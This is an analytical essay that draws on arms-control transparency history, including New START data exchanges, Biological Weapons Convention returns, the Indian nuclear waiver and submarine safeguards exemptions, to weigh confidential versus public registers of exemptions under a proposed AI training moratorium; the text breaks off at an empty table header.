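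At a missile base, the hosts first told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile and counted its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. Like the X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory, this procedure let inspectors check compliance while revealing little else.

A few random checks can make lying quite risky. Suppose a government understated the warheads on 5% of its missiles, and inspectors checked ten missiles a year. They would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>) of finding at least one false declaration in the first year, and a 79% chance over three years.

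The database also helped expose undeclared missiles. If an inspector or a satellite found a missile where the database listed none, that alone would be evidence of cheating. By contrast, a data centre missing from a register of AI exemptions could be legal.

The public saw much less than the governments did. Under the first START, anyone could read most of the data for each base, but not the exact coordinates. Article VII of New START allowed the governments to publish only the totals, unless both agreed to release more or one chose to publish its own details. The totals for September 2022 were 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers for Russia, and 1,420 warheads on 659 for the United States.

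After the change in 2011, the two governments went on to meet lower limits than before. If publication itself had been reassuring them, the change should have unsettled them. The comparison is loose because relations between them changed for many other reasons, but it fits the view that governments with the full files gain little from a public version.

The exchange showed Russia that the United States had more deployed missiles and bombers, and showed the United States that Russia had slightly more warheads on its own missiles and bombers. Neither tried to catch up, probably because both were under the same ceiling and could check that the other was too. Exemptions from an AI moratorium would remove that shared ceiling by letting one party exceed the limit that binds the rest.

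### After the exchange stopped

Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and by 2022 Russia was refusing to let them resume. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to keep to its limits. NTI, a research organisation that tracks nuclear weapons, reports that the United States responded by withholding its data and barring Russian inspectors.

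In May 2023 Washington nevertheless published its latest totals, 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia published nothing in return. By withholding its confidential files, Washington at least deprived Russia of information, which a government that already publishes everything cannot do when a rival stops cooperating.

The end of the data exchange did not lead to an immediate build-up. According to *After New START* (2026), US officials reported that Russia stayed below the limits until the treaty expired. But they had to judge this from a distance, and satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile.

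New START ended on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but Donald Trump replied, "if it expires, it expires" (quoted in Good Authority's *Good to Know as New START expires, what's next*). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Within two weeks, a State Department official had denied that any informal agreement existed, according to *No ‘gentlemen’s agreement’ with Russia on expired nuclear treaty* (2026).

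In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not discussing a replacement treaty and that Washington wanted a better one that included China. In September, DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reported the Kremlin's complaint that talks should already have started. In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but a statement of that kind does not disclose how many warheads are on a missile. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026) gives the Russian state media's account of the agreement.

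There is little firm public information about what either side has built since February. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that the United States had not announced an increase in its warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and convert some bombers to carry nuclear weapons again (Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*). This is Russia's account of the US position. The missing inspections matter most for this kind of reloading, because a government can do it on existing missiles without building new silos.

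Many arms control analysts expect a lack of information to make planning more pessimistic. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that worst-case planning could fuel competition if the two sides cannot reach a new agreement. In *No Losers*, Perkovich thinks the United States, Russia and China all lean towards worst-case thinking without mutual restraints. In *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security, says analyst Matt Korda*, Korda blames secrecy about stockpiles and deployments in particular.

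Better data would not end worst-case planning, though. McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) argues that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case", and he gave it when the United States had been counting Soviet launchers by satellite for years. Good information can rule out some of the more extreme cases, but a cautious planner will still prepare for the worst of those that remain.

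In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, doubts that information restrains anyone with hostile aims. He argues that Russia and China want to overturn the international order the United States wants to keep, and that greater transparency about weapons will not change their minds. He points out that the largest Soviet build-up of missiles suited to attacking American forces came after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

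That example shows that signing a treaty did not change Soviet aims. It is weaker evidence about exchanged data, because the 1972 treaty had no on-site inspections and nothing like New START's database. Trachtenberg's general doubt is harder to dismiss. Perkovich, who favours arms control, notes that neither side has reduced its deployed weapons since 2018, although they kept exchanging data for several more years. Neither government accepted a tighter ceiling, though a reassured government might have been expected to.

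The years from 2023 to 2026 also provide some evidence that losing the data does not quickly lead to a build-up. But the limits were still in force then, and both governments had more than a decade of detailed records, which will become less useful with time. Since February 2026 they have had neither limits nor fresh data, and China, which was never part of the exchange, is expanding its arsenal. If the United States or Russia now builds more weapons, it will be very hard to tell how much of the increase is due to the missing lists.

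### Public totals and confidential files

On balance, the missile record favours confidential exchange with inspection over publication. Khrushchev's 1959 claim was public, nobody could check it, and it made the United States more afraid. The START files were mostly for the other government, which could check them, and both sides kept to the treaty's limits while the exchanges continued. But the two periods differ in much more than disclosure. By 1991 the Cold War was ending, and both governments wanted to get rid of weapons.

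Public totals may still be useful to allies and legislators who cannot read the files. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official whom Korda quotes, calls it nonsensical to think that declassifying the number of American weapons would help an adversary, because the American force could survive an attack and strike back. That argument is persuasive for the United States today, but it would not have persuaded the Soviet Union in 1960, when it had four launchers and good reason to hide how few it had. In an AI moratorium, the leading country would likewise find it easiest to publish, and the country that was behind might see a demand for openness as a demand to reveal its weakness.

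The missile lists were also believable because they covered the whole permitted force and each entry referred to a numbered object that an inspector could check in person. Neither would be true of a register of exemptions. The closest AI equivalent to the missile lists would be the confidential register of chips in the November 2025 draft treaty.

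## Biodefence programmes declared under the ban on biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention restricts germs and toxins according to their intended use, because they can serve peaceful purposes. Under Article I, no state may hold them in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A government may still grow anthrax to test a vaccine, or spray harmless bacteria around a room to test a mask. A weapons programme would do much of the same work, which is why Vaynman and Volpe count biotechnology among the technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

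An exempted AI training run would raise the same difficulty, since often only its purpose would distinguish it from a forbidden one. But governments need no permission for biodefence. Each decides for itself that its work is protective, and may do as much of it as it likes. The convention is therefore good evidence of how rivals react to permitted work that looks like forbidden work, but poor evidence of whether they would respond to an exemption by claiming a matching one.

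### The yearly returns

In 1986 the convention's members agreed to send one another yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". In 1991 they added a form on biodefence programmes, which appears in the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015).

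A government first states whether it has a biodefence programme. If it does, it gives the programme's aims, main lines of research, funding and the share of that funding that goes to outside contractors. It then describes each facility that devotes a substantial proportion of its resources to the programme. Each description includes the address, the laboratory floor area at each level of containment, the staff, the budget, the germs under study, any outdoor tests and the past year's publications.

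The guide's model answer comes from Germany, whose military microbiology institute in Munich had 65 staff, 41 of them military, and 1,325 square metres of laboratories. It spent about €5 million in 2011, 40% of it on research and 25% on testing and evaluation. These figures measure the institute's size, much as FLOP and chip counts measure the size of a training run, and such measures become less useful as technology changes. For *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and independent experts. Some pointed out that research that once required large-scale production can now be done in a small laboratory, and that much dangerous work does not need the highest level of containment.

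More governments file returns than before. Until 2021, no more than half the members had done so in any year. In 2024, 113 did, out of a membership that is now 189, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). By August 2025, 35 members had never filed, down from 62 in 2020, according to a briefing by the head of the convention's support unit, transcribed by the United Nations (2025). CBW Events also says that asking for more detail might discourage governments from filing, while asking for less might make the returns worthless.

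Most returns are not public. Every member can read every return, but the support unit keeps each one behind a password unless the government that submitted it asks otherwise. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 returns for 2023, of which 31 (about 30%) were public. In 2025 the share was about 35%. Some interviewees thought certain governments might not know that their returns were restricted, because they had made the choice years ago and never revisited it.

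The convention has no inspectors, and nobody else has the job of checking the returns. Its support unit has four posts, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), and no mandate to analyse the returns. The unit's head reminded delegates that the returns are no substitute for verification and were not designed to assess compliance.

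Governments do not make up for this by studying each other's returns, which limits how much the returns can reassure them. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit surveyed about 60 of the officials who handle the returns. Of these, 29% said they never looked at other countries' returns, 30% said they hardly ever did, and only 7% said they looked regularly.

### What the Soviet Union declared

The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975 and at about the same time built Biopreparat, an enormous weapons research organisation that posed as a civilian one. Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health had 40 to 50 research and production facilities, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

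In public, the same government favoured openness. At the 1986 conference its delegation proposed legally binding measures to strengthen verification and offered to declare hazardous laboratories. It filed its return in October 1987. The US State Department's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988), a cable to the embassy in Moscow, lists the two military institutes declared in that return, one in Leningrad and the other with branches in Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk. The Soviets described both as working on defence.

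The Soviet return placed a military biology laboratory in Sverdlovsk, apparently at the site the Americans suspected of causing the outbreak. Washington called the return constructive and used it to ask more specific questions. The Soviets had supplied street addresses, but the Americans could not visit, so they asked for maps and coordinates. They also asked whether the laboratory was in or near a base that the press called Military Cantonment 19.

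The Soviet Union answered in August 1988 and corrected its answer in December. It also asked for fuller information on every laboratory with a Pentagon contract for biological defence. The United States replied in the State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989) that it would consider exchanging more data, but only reciprocally and step by step, beginning with lists of papers that scientists on both sides had already published. Nineteen months after the Soviet declaration, the two governments had got no further than correcting an address and offering to exchange these lists.

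Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, revealed far more about the system when he defected to Britain in October 1989. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses the Kremlin's own documents to trace the argument inside it. In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry suggested giving the Americans some information about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all earlier Soviet claims that the country had never had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down.

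Soviet officials kept up their lie because they feared disgrace, the same fear that is meant to make governments keep their promises. Their declarations were only a small part of what they had said over the years, but every false entry in a register gives a government another reason to keep lying.

The United States and Britain protested privately in May 1990. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Americans that his country had no biological weapons. British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived. In September 1992 a Russian deputy foreign minister admitted that the banned work had continued from 1946 until March 1992, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. Moscow's declarations from 1987 to 1991 had therefore left out an active weapons programme.

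Russia then agreed to let British and American experts visit any non-military biological site, take samples and interview staff, according to the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Russia also promised to clarify the form on past programmes that it had just filed. The three governments would consider confidentially exchanging information that their declarations had not recorded in detail. Even governments trying to rebuild trust therefore considered sharing the most sensitive history only in private. The visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s, before the Western experts had seen inside Russia's military laboratories.

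The yearly returns cannot have provoked the Soviet programme, which began decades before them. An American disinformation effort against Moscow doesn't seem to have provoked the treaty violation either. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* concludes, from interviews with former officials and scientists, that the effort did not affect the Soviet decision. Greater American candour would probably not have stopped the programme.

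Filing declarations regularly has not ended suspicion. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China has filed every year since 1989 and that its returns cover biodefence. The US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) nevertheless has a section on China's compliance with the convention, alongside sections on Russia, Iran and North Korea.

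### The American projects of 2001

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times described three American projects that the government had kept secret and left out of its returns:

- The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs.
- The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. It produced only harmless relatives of anthrax.
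- The Pentagon's intelligence agency planned to recreate a genetically altered anthrax strain developed by Russian scientists, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The administration argued that the convention allows protective work and that all three projects were protective. This is a reasonable argument for the germ factory and the anthrax, because whether the convention allows germs depends on their purpose and quantity. It is weaker for the bomblet, because a separate clause of Article I bans equipment designed to deliver germs "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict" and contains no explicit exception for defensive research. Some American officials had reportedly argued that the model broke this clause. Others replied that a model without a fuse, built to study a threat, was not a weapon.

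The wording of the biodefence form also leaves room for omissions. A government has to summarise its "principal" activities and list facilities that devote a "substantial proportion" of their resources to biodefence. Officials who wanted to leave out a small secret project could tell themselves that it was not a principal activity and did not use a substantial proportion of any facility's resources.

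The reaction abroad is hard to judge, because the attacks of 11 September came a week later and the anthrax letters soon after that. No government made a formal complaint under the convention. Specialists went on criticising American policy for years. *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (Arms Control Association, 2006) quotes a 2004 warning by Jonathan Tucker that work at the limits of what Article I permits could undermine the ban. It also cites Nicolas Isla and Iris Hunger, who wanted more transparency as a first step towards confidence.

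The secrecy looked worse because the United States had rejected a draft protocol in July 2001 that would have required declarations and visits. Officials told the newspaper that the need to protect such projects was a significant reason. At least one of the projects involved a real trade-off between transparency and security. Declaring the anthrax plan would have revealed to more than 140 governments that the American vaccine might fail, since even a restricted return goes to every member. Declaring the Nevada factory would have revealed much less, and the United States could have pointed out when the story broke that it had already declared it.

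### The laboratories in Ukraine

The projects of 2001 were secret, but the United States openly supported laboratories in Ukraine from 2005, at first largely to secure dangerous germs left over from Soviet times. The Pentagon said it had spent about $200 million on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia alleged that these laboratories were part of a weapons programme. UN officials told the Security Council that they knew of no such programme and had no mandate to investigate.

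Russia used both of the convention's procedures for complaints. It called a formal meeting under Article V, which obliges members to consult one another about problems. The meeting took place in Geneva in August and September 2022. The United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions, but the members did not agree on a conclusion.

In October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI, which no state had ever done, and asked it to set up a commission of inquiry. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

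The two procedures neither established a violation nor cleared the laboratories. The convention had no neutral inspectors, and a commission of Council members would have included both the accuser and the accused. Russia could also present the three votes against its proposal as a refusal to face an inquiry.

Russia used public information to add details to its allegations, such as the names of laboratories and contractors. That information probably didn't motivate the allegations, because Russia had a war to justify and had made similar ones about an American-funded laboratory in Georgia in 2018. Keeping the programme confidential might have made things worse, since Russian troops could have captured documents about it and presented them as proof of a secret programme.

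The yearly returns were of little use to either side. The form on research centres requires details only of laboratories at the highest containment level, and Ukraine has none. Its government could also reasonably regard a public health laboratory as outside any biodefence programme.

Russia has since proposed that members declare the military biological work they do in other countries. In a statement published by Embassy Life, it argues that this would settle the outstanding questions. Several people interviewed by Shearer and colleagues thought the proposal was politically motivated and feared that it would make ordinary health cooperation look sinister, especially in poorer countries. One was interested in the information in principle but couldn't take the proposal seriously because of the apparent motive. A party to an AI moratorium could similarly discredit a useful question by demanding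 a new field in the register mainly to embarrass a rival.

### Feeding accusations or answering them

These episodes support two opposite readings of partial disclosure. The first is that it gives accusers material. The Americans used the 1987 return to press Moscow about Sverdlovsk, and they were right to be suspicious. Russia used the public record of the Ukrainian laboratories to accuse them of making weapons, but has never shown that they were. A rival could use a register of AI exemptions in the same way, by pointing to an unusual purpose or an extended end date, whether or not anything was wrong.

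On the other reading, an honest state needs a record it can use to answer accusations. The United States and Ukraine had one when Russia accused them in 2022, and only China voted with Russia in the Security Council. But alliances explain some of the votes, and the ten members that abstained did not necessarily reject the accusations.

Cheap talk is also a problem for the second reading. The people Shearer and colleagues interviewed did not expect governments to declare anything incriminating, or anything others could not already find out. A dishonest return may therefore look much like an honest one, as the Soviet returns did, so the record mainly persuades those who already trust the government that wrote it.

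On this evidence, gaps in a record harm an honest state more than its entries do. Russia would probably have accused the United States over Ukraine whatever the record contained. In 2001 the omissions were part of the controversy, and they gave other governments reason to doubt the accurate returns. A government that joins a register should therefore be sure it can list every exempted run, including the embarrassing ones. If it can't, a register with vaguer entries for every run would be safer than a detailed one that omits some.

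The case for making the record public is weaker. The United States began publishing its returns in 2010, but this did not prevent Russia's complaints in 2022, and Russia could already read the returns as a member. Publication mainly adds outside readers. The independent experts in Shearer and colleagues' study wanted more returns made public so that they could do the analysis that governments neglect, and many of the diplomats agreed. Such outside analysis would be useful for AI too, particularly if most signatories lacked the staff to study the register themselves.

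Some of the benefits do not depend on anyone reading the returns. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that compiling the return had taught them about their own laboratories and the gaps in their rules. A government preparing entries for a confidential AI register would learn similar things about its own companies.

Inspection would do more than publication to reassure rivals. Under the November 2025 draft treaty on AI, a Chinese inspector would have to sign off on an American company's exempted run, and the company could cite that signature if Beijing later accused it of cheating. Nobody in the Ukrainian case had comparable evidence to cite. The signature would not address suspicions about an undeclared site.

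### The negotiations in 2026

The convention's members have been trying for decades to add some form of verification. Talks on a binding protocol began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001. In 2022 the members set up a new working group, which has to agree by consensus. It failed to finish its report in December 2025 (CBW Events, 2025) and made only modest progress in February 2026 (CBW Events, *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*, 2026).

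CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text by the end of August 2026, but that no state is committed to any paragraph until all states accept the whole. The section on the yearly returns is finished. After Iran and the United States had both asked for more time, Peru's delegate found wording that balanced proposals to change the forms against voluntary measures.

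Harder disputes remain over sanctions, the role of consensus and who may pay for assistance to poorer members. In August the United States raised questions about references to "legally-binding" verification. Russia and Iran have objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions.

The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a conference of all members will consider the results in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode without an agreement. The draft agreement would create another working group to discuss what verification arrangements might cover and whether they should be binding, but it would not send inspectors to any laboratory.

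## Nuclear exceptions for India and for submarines, and the states that asked for the same

Unlike biodefence, which countries can pursue without anyone's permission, two exceptions to the nuclear rules can show whether one country's exemption leads others to ask for the same. In 2008 the governments that export nuclear equipment waived their main rule for India. In 2021 Australia announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines, relying on an exception that had been in the inspection rules for half a century.

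A government that asks for an exemption another country has may have learned of it from a published record. It may also be reacting to an exemption it would have discovered anyway, or it may have wanted the same thing for years. Dates can rule out some of these explanations, because an exemption cannot have created an earlier plan, nor can its publication have prompted an earlier request. But the exemption may still have influenced a government with an older plan, because another country's success can make the plan look achievable and lead the government to revive it.

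### What the exporters waived for India

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states. It classes every other country as a non-nuclear-weapon state, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which have nuclear weapons but never signed the treaty. Governments that export nuclear goods coordinate their sales through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pakistan Presses Case for U.S. Nuclear Deal*, the group sharply restricted trade in 1992 with any non-nuclear-weapon state that does not open all its nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India would not open its weapons plants, so it could buy very little.

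The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lifted this restriction on 6 September 2008. Members could now sell India reactors, fuel and technology for civil facilities under IAEA inspection, while its weapons plants stayed closed. The waiver lists what India had undertaken to do:

- separate its civil facilities from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civil ones;
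- sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, for those civil facilities;
- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can make bomb material, from countries that lack it;
- control its nuclear exports and follow the group's guidelines;
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to stop making fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs.

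These conditions were fairly soft. The waiver describes them as voluntary steps and has no automatic penalty for abandoning them, although any member with concerns can call a meeting. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) points out that the text does not directly mention what would happen if India tested another bomb.

The text of the waiver is public, but members report the sales they approve under it only to one another, at the group's plenary meetings. A moratorium on AI training could work the same way, with each exemption announced publicly and the details of the training runs shared only with governments.

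### Pakistan's request for equal treatment

The United States and India had announced their plan on 18 July 2005, more than three years before the waiver. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, researchers working for the US Congress warned within three weeks that China could use the plan to justify supplying Pakistan.

That autumn, Pakistan asked Washington for a "cogent reason" for not offering it a similar deal, according to Dawn's *Pakistan seeks N-deal on par with India* (2005). It wanted equal treatment so that it could produce 8,800 megawatts of nuclear power within 25 years. By September 2006 the foreign minister, Khurshid Kasuri, was urging the suppliers to adopt criteria that any country could meet, according to Dawn's *Non-discriminatory approach on N-energy urged* (2006). Israel circulated a paper with a similar idea in March 2007.

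Pakistan had been asking for a similar exception for almost three years when the waiver was published, and Israel for a year and a half, so publication cannot have caused either request. Both countries could read about the proposal in the newspapers, but keeping it out of them would have made little difference, because the deal needed the consent of the US Congress and of every government in the suppliers' group, including China, Pakistan's closest nuclear partner.

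Pakistan had wanted foreign reactors long before 2005. China had built one for it at Chashma, in Punjab, and had agreed to build another. But when Pakistan demanded a general permission on India's terms, it cited India as the justification, which makes the demand a matching claim in the strict sense. The Indian exemption gave Pakistan something new to ask for and an argument for getting it.

The suppliers refused. Pakistan continued to complain of unfair treatment after 2008, the Arms Control Association reported. It has also retaliated by blocking negotiations for years on a treaty against making fissile material. India had promised to work for that treaty in return for its waiver, and the promise has achieved little. In an interview with the Arms Control Association, a Pakistani diplomat argued that the treaty would leave Pakistan vulnerable because the monitoring of India's civil fuel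 was inadequate.

The race models leave out the possibility that a country denied a matching exemption will withhold its agreement to something else, whether or not it starts a covert programme.

### China's reactors at Chashma

China helped Pakistan without getting a waiver. On 5 May 2004, just before the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided whether to admit China, the two countries signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. The other members accepted the contract as an exception because it predated China's membership. Citing people who were present, Hibbs (2011) reports in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* that China then told the group it did not intend to sell Pakistan any more power reactors.

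In October 2008, the month after India got its waiver, China agreed to build two more reactors. Outsiders heard little definite about them until March 2010, when Hibbs saw both listed among a state company's projects on a display panel at a trade exhibition in Beijing. That June, the other suppliers asked China about the reactors, and Chinese officials vaguely assured them that China would follow the rules.

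The American government decided to vote against an exemption for the new reactors, but China never asked for one. In September 2010 its foreign ministry said the reactors were "based on" a 2003 agreement with Pakistan, made before China joined the group. The Vivekananda International Foundation, an Indian think tank, notes that nobody had revealed this agreement before. World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* gives a different version of the argument, that the sale continued a 1985 accord. Most observers had understood the 2004 exception to cover only the first two reactors, according to a report quoted in the Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*.

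The sale went ahead despite the objections. IDSA's *China nurtures its nuclear nexus with Pakistan* records that the IAEA's Board endorsed inspections for the two reactors on 8 March 2011. India's representative was on the Board at the time. Further deals followed, including a reported Chinese loan of $6.5 billion for two reactors in Karachi.

Publishing the Indian waiver can't have caused any of this. China was a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose *NSG Public Statement* (2008) lists it among the governments that adopted the waiver by consensus, so it knew the terms before the public did. If a genuine agreement for four reactors existed in 2003, the waiver itself did not create the plan either, but such an agreement is hard to reconcile with what China reportedly told the other members in 2004.

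The timing suggests that the waiver at least encouraged China. A deal for two reactors probably takes longer than a month to arrange, but both governments had expected the Indian exemption since 2005 and could have prepared. Hibbs reports that China accepted the waiver while telling the group that it favoured "non-discrimination", and he thinks the American deal with India greatly changed the situation for China and Pakistan. A column in Rediff (2013) goes further, asserting that Beijing openly linked its sales to the waiver. However, China formally defended the sales by citing the old agreement. It had also sold Pakistan a reactor in 2004, before anyone had announced a deal for India, so it would probably have wanted to sell more even without the waiver.

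The 2003 agreement is the most awkward part of this history for opponents of publication. China could rely on it in 2010 partly because no public list showed which sales the group had excused when China joined. If a public list had named two reactors, the claim that it really covered four would have looked absurd. But the other governments had heard China's list in 2004 and still let the sale go ahead. American officials called the new reactors inconsistent with China's obligations but also expressed support for Pakistan's energy needs. They knew enough to object but were not willing to give up much to stop the sale.

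An AI moratorium would face the same problem with training runs that began before it took effect. A company might later argue that its government had excused a whole series of models, while the other government remembered an exemption for only one. A record of what each permission covered and when it ended would settle the dispute between the two governments, even if they kept it confidential.

### The submarine exception

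States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons sign agreements under which IAEA inspectors keep account of their nuclear material. Most of these agreements follow a model text published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 14 of the model lets a government take some of this material out of inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as fueling a submarine reactor.

The government first tells the agency what it intends to do and promises that the material will not go into weapons. The two then agree how long, or in what circumstances, inspections will stop. The agency must know the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, but it has no right to approve the military activity or see classified details. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. This gap in inspections worries specialists because a submarine can spend months at sea with its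 fuel on board, and some submarine fuel could be used in a bomb.

The submarine exception was public for nearly 50 years, and hardly any country tried to use it. Canada planned a fleet of nuclear submarines in 1987 but gave up two years later. Submarine reactors are very hard to build, and the United States had shared its technology only with Britain. Publishing a permission evidently does not prompt many requests when few countries can use it. An AI exemption would be much easier to use, since many companies could afford the training run.

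Australia therefore needed an arrangement with the IAEA and, more importantly, American consent to transfer the technology. On 15 September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS pact. According to the IAEA (2024), they told its director general that day that they would spend 18 months finding the best way to supply the submarines, and he informed the agency's Board the next day.

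China already has nuclear submarines, so it had no reason to ask for the same exemption. But it attacked the procedure, calling the transfer a proliferation risk and demanding that the IAEA's members decide how to handle it. The dispute has continued. In a September 2025 statement published by the UK government (2025), the three partners complained that one member state, evidently China, had repeatedly tried to add the subject to the Board's agenda. They argued that these attempts falsely implied that Australia was breaking the rules.

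The partners have kept the Board informed. By March 2026 the director general had issued four reports on Australia's programme, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026). The partners also argue that the treaty's drafters foresaw nuclear submarines, and in June they denied that the Board would be bypassed (Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna). But the arrangement was still unfinished that month. Once it is ready, the director general will send it to the Board for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board must approve it.

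This openness has not stopped China from objecting, and may not have reassured it. China may object more to the alliance and the submarines than to anything the reports could clarify. Each report and statement also gives China an occasion to repeat its objection, much as the public record of the Ukrainian laboratories gave Russia details for its accusations.

### The countries that came after Australia

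Brazil has been working on a nuclear submarine since the 1970s, and in 2008 France agreed to help with the parts other than the reactor. In 2022, within a year of the AUKUS announcement, Brazil formally opened talks with the IAEA on special inspection procedures. It may have found it easier to ask for these once Australia had done so, but its submarine program would have required the talks eventually.

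**Iran** is also a poor example of a country following Australia, because its plans predate AUKUS. An Iranian admiral announced work on a nuclear submarine in 2012. President Hassan Rouhani ordered planning for nuclear propulsion in December 2016, after the US Congress extended sanctions on Iran, and Iran told the IAEA in January 2018 that it had decided to build naval reactors in the future. AUKUS later gave Iranian officials grounds to complain of a double standard.

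**South Korea** is harder to classify. It had a secret submarine project in 2003 but abandoned it the next year after a newspaper exposed it. President Moon Jae-in reportedly asked Donald Trump in 2017 whether South Korea could buy a nuclear submarine, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Seoul’s Nuclear Submarine Breakthrough*. Trump seemed keen, but no sale followed. Some security specialists in Seoul were unhappy when the United States chose to help Australia in 2021.

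The Biden administration described the Australian deal as a "one-off", and no other country got one for four years. On 29 October 2025 President Lee Jae Myung asked Trump for submarine fuel, and by the next morning Trump had reversed the American position and approved a South Korean submarine (United States Studies Centre). According to The Strategist's *Why South Korea wanted an SSN deal with the US* (2025), the decision ended decades of American resistance to South Korea's military use of nuclear power.

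Changes of government explain the timing of Lee's request better than the publication of AUKUS, which came four years earlier. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Lee, who favoured the submarines, took office that June. Lee's arguments did not depend on Australia either. An expert quoted by The Korea Times (2025) thinks he deliberately mentioned China along with North Korea because he knew that Washington was preoccupied with China. He also offered to spend more on defence, according to *Trump says the U.S. will share closely held tech with South Korea* (Megerian and Boak, 2025). Earlier that year, North Korea had shown off a nuclear submarine under construction, which gave Seoul a more pressing reason to want one than anything in Australia did.

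Still, AUKUS probably made it easier for the United States to agree. When South Korea was asking before 2021, the United States had shared its submarine propulsion technology only with Britain. AUKUS promised the technology to Australia, an ally without nuclear weapons, and gave South Korea a method to copy. Australian Defence Magazine (2025) explains that South Korea's civil nuclear agreement with the United States bars military use of the nuclear material it covers. Australia had avoided a similar obstacle by using a different section of American law and signing a separate agreement in 2024. The Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea weighs dual-build option for nuclear-propelled submarines, following Australia’s model* treats this approach as a precedent for Korea.

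In September 2026 South Korea formally told the IAEA that it wanted to begin talks on an Article 14 arrangement, named after the clause in its inspection agreement (The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026)). South Korea plans to launch its first nuclear submarine in the mid-2030s. On 18 November China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, called this the second transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes, after AUKUS, and said that the Board and all member states should decide how to monitor the fuel. The United States replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026).

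The agency's first report on the programme came out around the same time. A South Korean official said that the agency had assessed the country's cooperation positively and confirmed that it had met its reporting duties (Jung, 2026, *IAEA gives positive assessment of S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project*). Nobody has yet settled who will supply the fuel.

Japan may be the closest to a real case of matching. Less than two weeks after the AUKUS announcement, two candidates to lead its governing party, Taro Kono and Sanae Takaichi, spoke in favour of nuclear submarines. Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. Within days of Trump's decision on South Korea, her defence minister said that the countries around Japan would all have nuclear submarines. These are expressions of interest rather than a request, and China's growing navy gives Japan a strong motive of its own. But the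 quick reactions and the minister's reference to his neighbours' submarines are what one would expect at the start of a matching claim.

### What publication itself added

The dates support different explanations for different countries.

| Country | What it wanted | Earliest sign | When the exemption it followed became known | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
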